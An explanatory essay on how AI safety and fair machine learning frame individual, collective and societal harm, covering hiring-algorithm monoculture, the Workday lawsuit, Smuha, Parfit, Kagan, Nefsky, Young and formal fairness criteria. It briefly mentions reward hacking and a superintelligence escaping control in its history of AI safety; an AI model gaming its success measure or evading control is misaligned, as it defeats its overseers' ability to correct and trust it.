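# Individual and Collective Framings of Harm in AI Safety and Fair Machine Learning

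## Individual, collective and societal harm, and the two fields that study them

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm a single person, a group of people or a whole society. Two research fields, AI safety and fair machine learning, study these harms. AI safety tries to prevent harm from AI systems, above all from capable systems that act against human intentions. Fair machine learning defines, measures and reduces unjust differences in how learned models (programs that derive their rules from data) treat people. It is part of AI ethics, a wider field that also studies accountability and the social effects of AI. Neither AI safety nor fair machine learning deals only with individual harm or only with collective harm, as an ordinary case shows.

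A model that screens résumés for an employer might reject a well-qualified applicant because her résumé has an odd layout, which is a mistake about one person. It might also reject Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones, a pattern that can be seen only by comparing decisions about many applicants. If every employer in town buys the same model, the applicant with the odd layout is rejected wherever she applies, and so is everyone else the model wrongly rejects. This outcome is usually called systemic exclusion, the rejection of one person by every decision-maker in a domain. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adopts another existing name for it, "algorithmic blackballing".

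Real hiring records show rejections at all three levels. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics, which scores applicants on online games rather than résumés. The vendor's models gave negative recommendations for roughly 42% of applications. About one in ten of the positions the researchers could test showed adverse impact on Black applicants by the US regulator's standard. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. The researchers did not test whether the games predict good work, so they could not determine which rejections were mistakes.

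Whether a pending American lawsuit proceeds collectively may depend on whether the alleged harm is described as one shared policy or many separate decisions. Derek Mobley alleges that companies using screening tools from the software firm Workday rejected him from more than 100 positions, as HR Dive reports, and he claims discrimination by age, race and disability. In May 2025 a federal court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the court held Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy", namely the use of Workday's AI to score and screen applicants. More than 15,000 people joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Workday asked the judge to dissolve the group, arguing that recruiters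 at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge the matter job by job. The court will hear that motion in March 2027 and has not ruled on whether the software discriminated.

### Smuha's three types of harm

The legal scholar Smuha (2021) offers a vocabulary for such disputes in *Beyond the individual*. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, including a breach of rights, and classifies harms by whose interest suffers. Her running example is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A person who is discriminated against because of the system suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the members of a group, who may not know one another. Societal harm goes beyond that sum and damages an interest that society shares. In this example, people of every colour, including those the system never scans, have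 an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha also finds societal harm when campaigns use personal data to manipulate voters, and when officials rely on opaque software to allocate welfare benefits or detect tax fraud.

Smuha points out that the law gives most people who have an interest in living among equals no way to defend it. This holds even if, as one could object, the interest still belongs to individuals, so that societal harm is only individual harm spread very thinly across many people.

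Smuha describes European law as leaving enforcement largely to individuals who can show that a practice infringed their own rights or caused them demonstrable damage. Often such a person does not know that an AI system was involved, or cannot prove that it caused the damage. She calls this the knowledge gap problem. Someone who does know may find the damage too small to justify a challenge (the threshold problem). Others have consented to the practice for personal gain, but their consent does not protect third parties whom the practice later affects (the egocentrism problem). A successful complaint remedies the harm to the complainant's own interest but may leave the harm to the shared interest unremedied. Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from many uses by many organisations, none of which did enough on its own to attract blame.

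The Workday filings illustrate the knowledge gap. The company argues in its defence that there is "no evidence" its AI features ever scored the great majority of the 15,000. According to Bot Mutiny, it adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If this is accurate, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the employer had switched on such a feature. The knowledge gap is therefore a problem for claims of collective harm as well as for claims made on behalf of society.

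Smuha looks for remedies in EU environmental law, which does not depend on a victim coming forward. Authorities must assess the effects of large projects before approving them. A public agency publishes independent data on the state of the environment. Members of the public can request information, comment on plans and challenge decisions in court without showing that they were harmed themselves. Smuha proposes equivalents for AI. She admits that measurement is the weak point, because an oil spill is easier to see than a decline in the rule of law. She suggests breaking societal interests into parts that can be scored, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index.

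The EU has since passed its AI Act, but Lund argues in *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade, that EU rules still respond to individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causes. As a result, Lund argues, they miss effects that accumulate from lawful recommendation and ranking systems. Lund calls for stronger enforcement and better access to data under the existing acts, rather than new legislation. Both works make arguments about the design of law and do not measure how much societal harm AI has done.

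### Who bears the harm, what causes it, and what designers optimise

The three descriptions of the résumé model do not quite match Smuha's three types. Someone whom every employer rejects suffers individual harm by Smuha's definitions, because she is an identifiable person whose own interests are set back. Her case differs in its cause, which is the combined purchases of many employers. Societal harm requires further damage to an interest that everyone shares, such as a labour market open to all. Smuha allows for such cases when she asks for a broader view of harm on the "causing side" as well as the "suffering side". It therefore helps to ask separately who bears a harm and what causes it, including whether the cause is one system or many that interact.

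The optimisation target, meaning the quantity or rule that a system's designers try to maximise or satisfy, also matters. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It also tried to remove bias from each model, as Bommasani and colleagues describe. Neither aim covers what happens to an applicant across employers. Some applicants failed with every client they tried, although no designer had failed at the task the company had set.

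Human extinction would harm everyone, and in that sense no harm is more collective, yet the classic accounts trace it to one agent. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) starts its history of AI safety with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom, a philosopher, is known for the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips because its makers told it to produce them. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built by current methods would escape control and end humanity. In stories like these, a single system harms the whole species, and the remedy is to get that system's objective right.

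A group fairness metric is a statistic that should be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. US regulators compare selection rates. If a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which falls below the "four-fifths" threshold and can prompt an investigation if the gap is also statistically significant. This ratio describes how groups are treated and can't be calculated from a single application, but it covers only one model used for one job. An employer can pass the test even if every other employer also rejects the people it turns down.

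### Two fields with different histories

Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, compared the fields by the danger that first moved each of them. For AI safety that danger was extinction, and for fair machine learning it was inequality. (They also discuss a third field, which studies robots and other automated systems that work around people, and whose founding worry was accidents.)

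AI safety grew from the fear that researchers would build a machine too capable for them to control. Its researchers worked on a long time scale, and much of what they produced was forecasts. Their central technical problem was value alignment, or whether an agent's programmed objective matches those of the relevant humans or of humanity as a whole. These human objectives can differ, since what the operator wants may not be good for everyone else. Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so researchers looked for ways to make an agent pursue the goal its designers intended rather than the one they specified, for instance by having it infer a human partner's aims from that person's behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from 2016, brought these worries closer to everyday engineering. Roytburg and Miller list its five topics: harmful side effects, reward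 hacking (an agent gaming its measure of success), supervision of systems too complex for people to check step by step, safe exploration, and reliability under conditions unlike those in training.

Most of this work treats a single agent as the cause of harm. Exceptions include the work on AI arms races that Andrus and colleagues mention. The danger there would be structural, meaning that it would result from incentives or interactions among many actors and nobody could trace it to one faulty system or bad actor.

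Researchers in fair machine learning worked on a short time scale, with particular models and imperfect data. They usually studied classifiers, models that sort cases into categories, which developers had until then judged mainly by accuracy. Data-mining researchers had been growing more concerned about bias for some years when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of racial inequality in software for pretrial detention decisions. Around the same time, legal scholars argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. Fair machine learning researchers responded by adding fairness criteria to accuracy. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, and group fairness requires equal acceptance or error rates across groups. Designers cannot satisfy all of these criteria at once, so they have to decide which biases matter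 most.

Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers frame alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers frame it as a problem of justice. Safety researchers attribute a system's failure to a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers hold that a system fails because it perpetuates existing inequities at scale, and they ask whose interests its objective represents.

Andrus and colleagues criticised both fields. They argued that every technical researcher draws a boundary around the system under study, and that this boundary often leaves out the part of society where the harm occurs. Some work in fair machine learning treated loan decisions and pretrial detention as the same problem, although banks and courts differ in obvious ways. AI safety research considered how a technology changes its surroundings, but only in narrowly formal terms. A researcher who draws the boundary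 around one screening model has excluded the labour market as a possible cause of harm, whichever fairness criterion they apply to the model.

Their comparison describes the fields as they stood in 2021, when fairness researchers mostly studied single classifiers and safety researchers mostly studied agents that did not yet exist. Both now study language models that companies have released and people use. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, examines the hiring problem with language models instead of classifiers. In its simulation, 20 firms each pick a model at random to rank the same résumés, and each interviews its top quarter. About 20% of applicants get no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings were unrelated, though some of those applicants may simply be a poor fit for the job. Roytburg and Miller describe AI security, a field related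 to AI safety that adapts its older concerns to present-day systems.

The two fields study a common object, but there has not yet been much exchange between them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reviewed 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but 95.4% of the papers did not engage with the other field. The motives of 2021 are still visible in these results, since ethics papers still concentrate on injustice and tangible harm, and safety papers on anticipating what more capable systems might do.

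### Whether "safety" should cover systemic harm

Some institutions would like the word "safety" to cover both sets of concerns. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) collects calls for this broader meaning. The UK's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted a definition that includes structural harms such as the erosion of democratic institutions.

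Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York judge these proposals from the standpoint of system safety, an engineering discipline that spread through industries such as nuclear power and aviation between the 1950s and the 1980s. In this field, risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and a system is safe if its risk is acceptable. Harm has traditionally meant physical damage to people and property, and more recently to the environment.

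They agree that physical damage is too narrow a standard for AI, but they resist extending it to systemic harm. Their first reason is practical, since engineers have to identify, analyse and evaluate risks, and systemic harms make each step difficult. These harms are indirect, take a long time to appear, and depend on politics, culture and economic structure as well as on the software. Tests of a model's outputs will not reveal them. Their second reason is that the concept of safety would no longer have clear limits. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

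The practical reason is more convincing as a description of current methods than as a limit on what safety could cover. Safety engineers eventually began to address environmental damage, as Fearnley and colleagues themselves point out, and pollution can also be slow, cumulative and hard to trace to one source. Smuha uses environmental protection as a precedent for the opposite conclusion. The argument may also exclude too much. Forecasts of extinction also involve long horizons, speculative assumptions and political circumstances, so a strict reading would exclude much of AI safety as Andrus and colleagues describe it.

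Fearnley and colleagues instead propose adding psychological harm, meaning emotional or mental suffering or distress. They cite the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological". They deliberately set the threshold low enough to include even frustration, and leave the question of how much harm is acceptable to the risk assessment. To show that engineers could manage psychological harm, they draw a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool with an undesired event in the middle, here a chatbot's toxic output. Causes and preventive measures go on the left, and consequences and ways to limit them go on the right.

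This widens the kinds of harm that count but mostly keeps the other assumptions of system safety, which are that the person harmed is an individual, usually a user, and that the cause is one system. One of their own examples doesn't fit the second assumption well. Dora is an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If it handles all the simple cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. The distress is psychological and the clinicians are identifiable, but the cause is the way a hospital divides work around the software. Dora could contribute to the burnout even if it performed every consultation perfectly.

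Fearnley and colleagues assign systemic harm to "ethical AI", which covers social, political and economic harms as well as physical and psychological ones. They call safe systems a subset of ethical systems, but strictly only the harms are nested this way, since a system can be safe and still unjust. Assigning systemic harm to ethical AI settles which field should handle it but not how to assess it, and they concede that high-level principles about the societal effects of AI are a long way from workable practice.

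## Philosophical arguments about harms that no single person or system accounts for

Smuha's category of societal harm assumes that damage to a society can exceed the sum of what happens to its members. Philosophers disagree about whether it can. Value individualists hold that only the lives of individuals matter in themselves. On their view, a court system or a free press has value because of what it does for people, and its decay is bad only because it makes some people's lives worse. They can accept that the damage is hard to trace or falls on people not yet born, but they deny that there is any harm beyond the effects on individuals.

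Their opponents reply that some goods exist only between people. The philosopher Charles Taylor called such goods "irreducibly social". A shared language is one, and equal standing among citizens is plausibly another, since it is a relation that nobody can own a portion of. Suppose officials start to allocate welfare benefits with software they cannot explain, and by luck every claimant receives what she would have received anyway. Someone who believes in shared goods can say that the relation between citizens and officials has already deteriorated. An individualist has to find a person whose life has gone worse, or conclude that no harm has yet occurred. The individualist can point to the claimants, because it is arguably bad for a person to depend on decisions that nobody can justify to her, even when they go her way. If so, the two sides agree about most cases and differ over how to describe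 them.

Counting only individuals does not remove every difficulty, because sometimes many people suffer and no one's act seems to hurt anybody.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, built the standard example out of two cases. In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each, and every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot notice the effect of any single turn, but after a thousand turns he is in severe pain. In the second case, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every machine still receives a thousand turns, so the victims suffer the same severe pain, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

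Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the torturers had stopped doing wrong, and he considered two explanations of why they still act wrongly. The first is that each torturer's effects add up. If pain can worsen by an amount too small to notice, each torturer slightly increases the pain of a thousand people, and the total equals the pain he used to inflict on one. The second is that the torturers cause harm together. Parfit argued that an act that harms no one may still be wrong if it is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people". He had reached this principle through a simpler case, in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed. Neither shooter makes a difference, given what the other does, but together they kill the victim.

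To choose between the explanations, Parfit imagined a torturer working alone on a day when natural causes have already put each victim in about as much pain as five hundred turns would. This torturer presses his button once. He belongs to no group, so if he acts wrongly, it must be because of the sum of his own tiny effects. Parfit was inclined to think that he does act wrongly, but knew many people who disagreed, so he preferred to base his argument on what groups do.

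The version of the principle that he applied to the torturers covers only people who know the facts and believe that enough others will act the same way. It therefore does not cover an employer unaware that its competitors have bought the same screening software, no matter how many applicants the combined purchases exclude.

Parfit also rejected dividing the total effect equally among the contributors. In his example, four people standing on a platform can lift a hundred trapped miners to safety. Four are already on their way, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. If the five shared the credit equally, each would count as saving twenty miners, so the fifth should join them. But the miners would be saved without her, and the ten others would die. Assigning harm to AI companies in proportion to their market share would be misleading for the same reason.

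Systemic exclusion is quite different from the torture cases. When ten employers all reject an applicant, each makes a large difference to her, given what the other nine do, because she would have an offer if that one employer had decided differently. The torture cases are a better model for harms such as a slow loss of trust in elections, to which each misleading message adds very little.

### Whether one contribution makes a difference

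Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tried to explain what is wrong with such acts without appealing to groups. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25, so only every 25th sale prompts him to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore that one more chicken suffers, the same as if the butcher had ordered a single chicken for her. More generally, if *n* acts together do total harm *B*, and one unknown act among them triggers all of it, each act has an expected harm of *B/n*. Kagan suggested that overfishing, and perhaps some pollution, works this way.

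The calculation requires the customer's own chance of crossing the threshold to match the average. Julia Nefsky, the main critic of Kagan's argument, doubts that the two always match. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post that disputes her view, she argues that someone who learns about buffers in the supply chain may be confident that their purchase is nowhere near a threshold.

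The torture machine seems harder for Kagan, because no single turn appears to have even a small chance of mattering. He replied that the case as described is impossible. Asked whether he is in pain, the victim would say no at setting zero and yes at setting 1,000. If every setting felt the same as the one before it, his answer could never change. So it must change at some setting, if only from a confident no to a hesitant one, and at that setting one torturer has made a difference the victim can feel.

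In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett sets out Nefsky's objection that Kagan's argument fails whether it is about the victim's pain or his answers about that pain. If it is about the pain, it is a form of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to that paradox, so Kagan cannot use it as a simple proof that a sharp boundary exists. If it is about the answers, it assumes that a change in what the victim reports always marks a change in what he feels. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) partly agrees with both Kagan and Nefsky, arguing that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every such case, but that the victim may be unable to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter, crossing that threshold need not do any harm.

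To get around the paradox, Barnett imagines ten thousand thirsty travellers on a staircase, one on each step. The canteen on the lowest step holds one drop of water, the next holds two, and so on up to a full pint. If a single drop never affects anyone's suffering, every traveller above the bottom could move down a step without suffering more, and the one at the bottom could go to the top and drink the pint. One person would gain a great deal and nobody would lose. Yet there would still be one traveller on each step, so total suffering can hardly have fallen. Barnett concludes that a drop can matter. This argument is more persuasive than Kagan's because it does not depend on what anyone reports, though it does not show that any particular contributor's drop matters.

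In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky also criticizes Parfit's appeal to groups. She asks why a person whose act changes nothing should count as a member of the group that does the harm, and notes that Parfit later admitted that his rules for membership excluded the acts he wanted to include. For the philosopher Christopher Kutz, membership depends on intention, and people act together when each intends to do a part in a joint project. Drivers who warm the climate have no joint project, and neither do employers who happen to buy from the same vendor.

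Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, develops the objection with a case in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. If the reason to pour is only that it expresses solidarity, holding up a banner would do just as well. If the reason is that pouring helps, we still need an explanation of how it helps when one pint makes no difference. Her answer is that an act can make progress towards an outcome without determining whether the outcome occurs. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* defends a related idea, that people have some reason to avoid making a harm more secure, meaning roughly that more would have to change to prevent it.

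### Young's account of structural injustice

The political theorist Iris Marion Young wrote about people who follow accepted rules and jointly produce an injustice that none of them intends. The central example in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) is Sandy, a single mother of two whose building a developer has bought to convert into condominiums. She works in a suburban shopping mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses. Flats near the mall cost too much, and the waiting time for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out, and after two months finds a one-bedroom flat. The landlord requires a deposit of three months' rent, which is a common policy, but she no longer has the money and now faces homelessness.

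Nobody in this story has mistreated Sandy, and the letting agent went out of his way to help her. Young nevertheless calls her position unjust, because it results from how housing markets, planning rules and lending normally work. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) defines structural injustice as a condition in which institutions together put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power over them or access to abundant resources.

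Young warned against treating structures as things that exist apart from what people do. Sandy herself helps to reproduce them when she follows others in preferring the suburbs. So Sandy suffers an individual harm with a structural cause, and Young's account doesn't require a further harm to society over and above its members.

Young argued that the usual model of responsibility, which depends on finding the agent whose action caused the damage, fails in such cases. A buyer of a renovated city flat may know that purchases like hers displace poorer tenants, but no one can connect her purchase to Sandy's eviction. Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone who contributes to the process has a responsibility to work to remedy the injustice. Their contribution makes them responsible, even though they neither directed the process nor intended the result.

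Iris Marion Young applied her social connection model to clothing made in sweatshops, an industry in which the retailer J.C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains that this responsibility is political rather than moral or legal, and that shoppers who buy the clothes do nothing morally wrong. People meet this responsibility by acting with others to change the process that produces the injustice. Young suggested that they judge their part by their connection to the injustice, their power, their privilege and their interest in change.

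These four considerations can show that a retailer should do more than a shopper, but not how much either must do. Beck (2020) agrees in *Two forms of responsibility* that structural injustice calls for a new conception of responsibility, but rejects several assumptions behind Young's division between the two models.

### Whether many small losses can outweigh one large loss

Utilitarians add up gains and losses across people and choose the option with the best total. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), instead holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Each objection has to come from one person's standpoint, so a thousand people with trivial complaints cannot combine them into a serious one.

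Utilitarians and contractualists can disagree about which harm to prevent. In one example, an employer can screen 1,000 applicants with software or interview them all. The software wrongly rejects one person, who spends 500 more hours looking for work. Interviewing everyone avoids that mistake but takes an hour of each applicant's time. Every lost hour in this example is equally bad, no matter who loses it. A utilitarian would choose the software because the total loss is 500 hours rather than 1,000. A contractualist compares the largest loss to any one person under each option, and would choose the interviews because no one loses more than an hour.

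Some critics of adding up harms across people object that nobody experiences the total. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answered that this confuses how suffering feels with how bad it is, and that equal concern for each person requires counting each one. He later gave an argument from repetition, which *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes. It seems right to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others one minute each. But if a community of just over a million people made that choice once for each member, everyone would gain a year, which is about half a million minutes, and forgo about a million minutes.

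The same reasoning applies to the hiring case. Over 1,000 decisions with the same applicants, each person would lose 1,000 hours to interviews. If software rejected a different person each time, each would lose only 500 hours, so everyone should prefer the software. Even for a single decision, an applicant with the same chance of rejection as everyone else expects to lose only half an hour. Both arguments fail if the same person is rejected every time, and the contractualist objection to shared hiring algorithms is based on that possibility.

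Barnett describes an intermediate view from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if a person would be permitted to satisfy the weaker claim for herself rather than the stronger one for somebody else. If nobody may protect one hour of her own time rather than 500 hours of a stranger's, the interview hours don't count against the 500, however many there are. A loss of 100 hours per person might count.

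### Which disputes affect what a developer should measure

The dispute over aggregation matters most to an AI developer because it concerns what the system should optimise. A utilitarian can use total or average losses, but a contractualist needs to know the largest loss to any one person, which an average does not show. Measuring that loss requires linking decisions about the same person over time and across clients.

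Young's account of what causes harm also changes what to measure. In addition to its own system's errors, a developer who accepted it would measure the options people have left after many institutions have acted, and the harms AI assistants cause to people who never use them.

The dispute between Kagan and Nefsky would change much less. Both accept that the torturers together cause severe pain, but they disagree about why each torturer has a reason to stop. Either way, the combined effect is the quantity to track, though Kagan's approach makes it more useful to estimate where thresholds lie. A developer whose model holds millions of conversations is closer to a torturer in the Bad Old Days, since all the small effects come from one source and the developer can add them up.

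Whether societies can suffer harm of their own also makes little difference. Individualists and their opponents would both monitor public trust in courts or elections, individualists because it helps predict how people's lives will go and their opponents because they consider it good in itself. They would disagree over a case like the benefits software that leaves every claimant with the right payment, where an individualist might see trust fall and decide that no remedy was needed.

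## Formal criteria in fair machine learning, from individuals to groups to populations

A developer who wants to limit a harm has to express it as something a computer can calculate. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) reports that researchers in fair machine learning have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness for this purpose. Many are versions of individual fairness or group fairness, and researchers normally apply both kinds to one model's decisions about one set of applicants. They have done less work on how those decisions later affect the population.

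### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave the standard definition of individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They had in mind a newspaper report about a credit card company that used people's browsing and shopping data to choose which cards to show them, which could steer minorities towards worse offers. They wanted a rule that would let such a company pursue its own interests but stop it from discriminating.

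The rule compares people in pairs. Take two people, x and y. M(x) stands for the probabilities with which x receives each possible outcome, and M(y) for those of y. The number d(x, y) states how much the two people differ in the respects that matter for the task, and D measures how far apart their probabilities are. A model is individually fair if, for every pair,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has an 80% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 70% and 90%. The definition uses probabilities because any fixed cut-off gives opposite results to people just above and just below it, however similar they are.

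The company still aims to minimise its own expected loss, subject to the rule, and Dwork and colleagues showed that a computer can solve this problem efficiently. Individual fairness therefore limits how a company may pursue this goal but does not add anyone else's interests to it.

The rule also doesn't require a model to treat anybody well, since a model that gives everyone the same chances always satisfies it. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines a system that advises a college to reject every applicant. The system treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded at college still have good reason to complain.

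If two people are at distance 0 under d, the model must give them identical chances, and if they are at distance 1, their chances may differ by any amount. Whoever chooses d therefore largely decides what fairness means. Dwork and colleagues called choosing this metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it publicly, and conceded that it would probably be only society's best current approximation to the truth.

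*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) suggests measuring similarity by the actuarial risk score, which represents a policyholder's expected loss. Two drivers with the same expected claims then count as similar. If a driver has higher expected claims than an equally careful driver elsewhere because thefts are common in her poor neighbourhood, the two do not count as similar. The rule that similar people should be treated similarly therefore lets the insurer charge her more. Someone who thinks she should not pay more because of thefts in her neighbourhood can accept the rule and still reject the metric.

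### Group criteria and a worked example

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a model to accept the same proportion of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed criteria that also take account of who is qualified. Equal opportunity requires the model to accept qualified people at the same rate in every group. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for unqualified people. According to *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018), equalised odds was proposed because demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups contain different shares of qualified people.

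Suppose 200 people apply for 90 places. Group A has 100 applicants, 60 of them qualified, and Group B has 100 applicants, 30 of them qualified. There are exactly enough places for everyone who is qualified.

| Selection rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal acceptance rates, qualified people first | 45 | 45 | A: 45 of 60 (75%); B: 30 of 30 (100%) | A: 0 of 40; B: 15 of 70 (21%) |
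| Perfect prediction | 60 | 30 | A: 60 of 60; B: 30 of 30 | A: 0 of 40; B: 0 of 70 |
| Lottery (averages) | 45 | 45 | 45% in each group | 45% in each group |

Demographic parity requires the selector to accept 45 people from each group. Even a selector who can recognise every qualified applicant must then reject 15 qualified people in Group A and accept 15 unqualified people in Group B. This violates individual fairness if equally qualified people are at distance 0 from each other, because a qualified applicant's chance of acceptance is 75% in Group A and 100% in Group B.

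A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds, and individual fairness with this metric. But it accepts 60 people from Group A and 30 from Group B. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold.

Demographic parity and individual fairness can be satisfied together in only one way. If every qualified person has a chance p of acceptance and every unqualified person a chance q, equal acceptance rates require 60p + 40q = 30p + 70q, so p = q. The result is a lottery that gives everyone a 45% chance and, on average, leaves out about half of the qualified applicants. Dwork and colleagues found the same problem with loan advertisements. When almost every member of a minority has a low credit score, imposing both parity and their pairwise rule leaves only trivial solutions, such as showing everyone the advertisements with the same probabilities.

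They also calculated that an individually fair model can depart from parity by up to the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that people in one group would have to move for its profile to match the other's. For Group B to match Group A, 30 of its 100 people would have to become qualified. If the distance between a qualified and an unqualified person is 1, the earthmover distance is 0.3, so acceptance rates can differ by up to 30 percentage points, which is the gap the perfect predictor produces.

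Equal opportunity on its own is a weak requirement. A selector with 90 places could accept 40 of the 60 qualified people in Group A and 20 of the 30 in Group B, which is two-thirds of each, and then give the remaining 30 places to unqualified members of Group A, leaving that group with 70 places in total. Equalised odds forbids this, because the selector would have accepted three-quarters of the unqualified people in Group A and none of those in Group B.

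Demographic parity can also be abused. An employer who wanted to discredit Group B could fill its 45 places with unqualified people and later point to their poor results. Dwork and colleagues called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They added that parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for parts of it, so a model could satisfy parity for women and for Black applicants and still disadvantage Black women.

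### What counts as proof of unfairness

A qualified applicant from Group A whom the selector rejected could point to an unqualified applicant from Group B whom it accepted. Those two people are enough to show unequal treatment, whatever happened to the other 198. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that individual notions of fairness are distinctive because any violation can be proved with a small set of people. For the rule of Dwork and colleagues, two people are enough.

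No fixed number of people is enough to prove a breach of demographic parity, because any set of decisions could belong to a larger population in which the groups' acceptance rates are equal. If two groups each have 45 of 100 applicants accepted, adding one accepted applicant to Group A makes the rates unequal, and adding further applicants could make them equal again.

An individual notion of fairness helps a person bring a complaint because, unlike a difference in rates, it lets her say which decision was unfair to her. She still has to find the other applicant, however, so it does not solve Smuha's knowledge gap.

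Ben-David and colleagues also argue that a useful individual notion of fairness must identify who was mistreated. Under the original rule, a model is unfair whenever it treats similar people differently, but the rule does not identify which of them was wronged. Suppose that 100 similar people apply and a model accepts one. The other 99 have grounds to complain, but the fix that changes the fewest decisions is to reject the accepted applicant too, which would satisfy the rule without making anyone better off.

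Once a notion of fairness identifies the people it counts as mistreated, researchers can compare their numbers across groups. Under the notion that nobody may lose a place to someone less qualified, using demographic parity in the worked example mistreats 15 people in Group A and nobody in Group B. These counts reveal a group pattern while still tracking individual complaints, but they depend on accurate records of who is qualified.

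### Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict

Many technical papers treat individual and group fairness as competing goals and look for a compromise. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that this misdescribes the disagreement. Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from a disadvantaged group by 100 points on the SAT, an American admissions test. It can build this belief into an individual metric by treating an applicant from that group who scored 1,500 as similar to an applicant from outside the group who scored 1,600. It can also express the belief through a group criterion by requiring equal acceptance rates.

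A college that thinks the gap reflects people's own choices also has two options. It can compare raw scores, or it can adopt calibration, a group criterion that requires a given score to predict success equally well in every group. On this account, the real conflict is between beliefs about why the groups differ, and each belief can be expressed as an individual or a group criterion.

The worked example supports Binns if the selector believes either that discrimination explains the whole gap between the groups or that the gap is entirely genuine and unobjectionable. In the first case, 30 people in Group B whom the records show as unqualified are really as good as the qualified applicants in Group A, so each group contains 60 qualified people. Drawing 45 at random from each 60 gives every qualified applicant the same 75% chance and satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and individual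 fairness. In the second case, the selector can accept 60 people from Group A and 30 from Group B, and has no reason to want equal rates.

If discrimination explains half of the gap, Group B has 45 qualified people. Taking 45 from each group would again give qualified applicants a 75% chance in Group A and a guaranteed place in Group B. A fairer selector would give all 105 qualified people the same chance, about 86%, and so accept roughly 51 from Group A and 39 from Group B. This satisfies individual fairness with the corrected metric and equal opportunity with the corrected records, so Binns is right that both families contain a suitable version. But it doesn't satisfy demographic parity, and the selector can find it only by estimating how much of the gap discrimination explains, and this can't be determined from the applicants' records. Binns accepts that agreeing on such assumptions is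 empirically and politically difficult.

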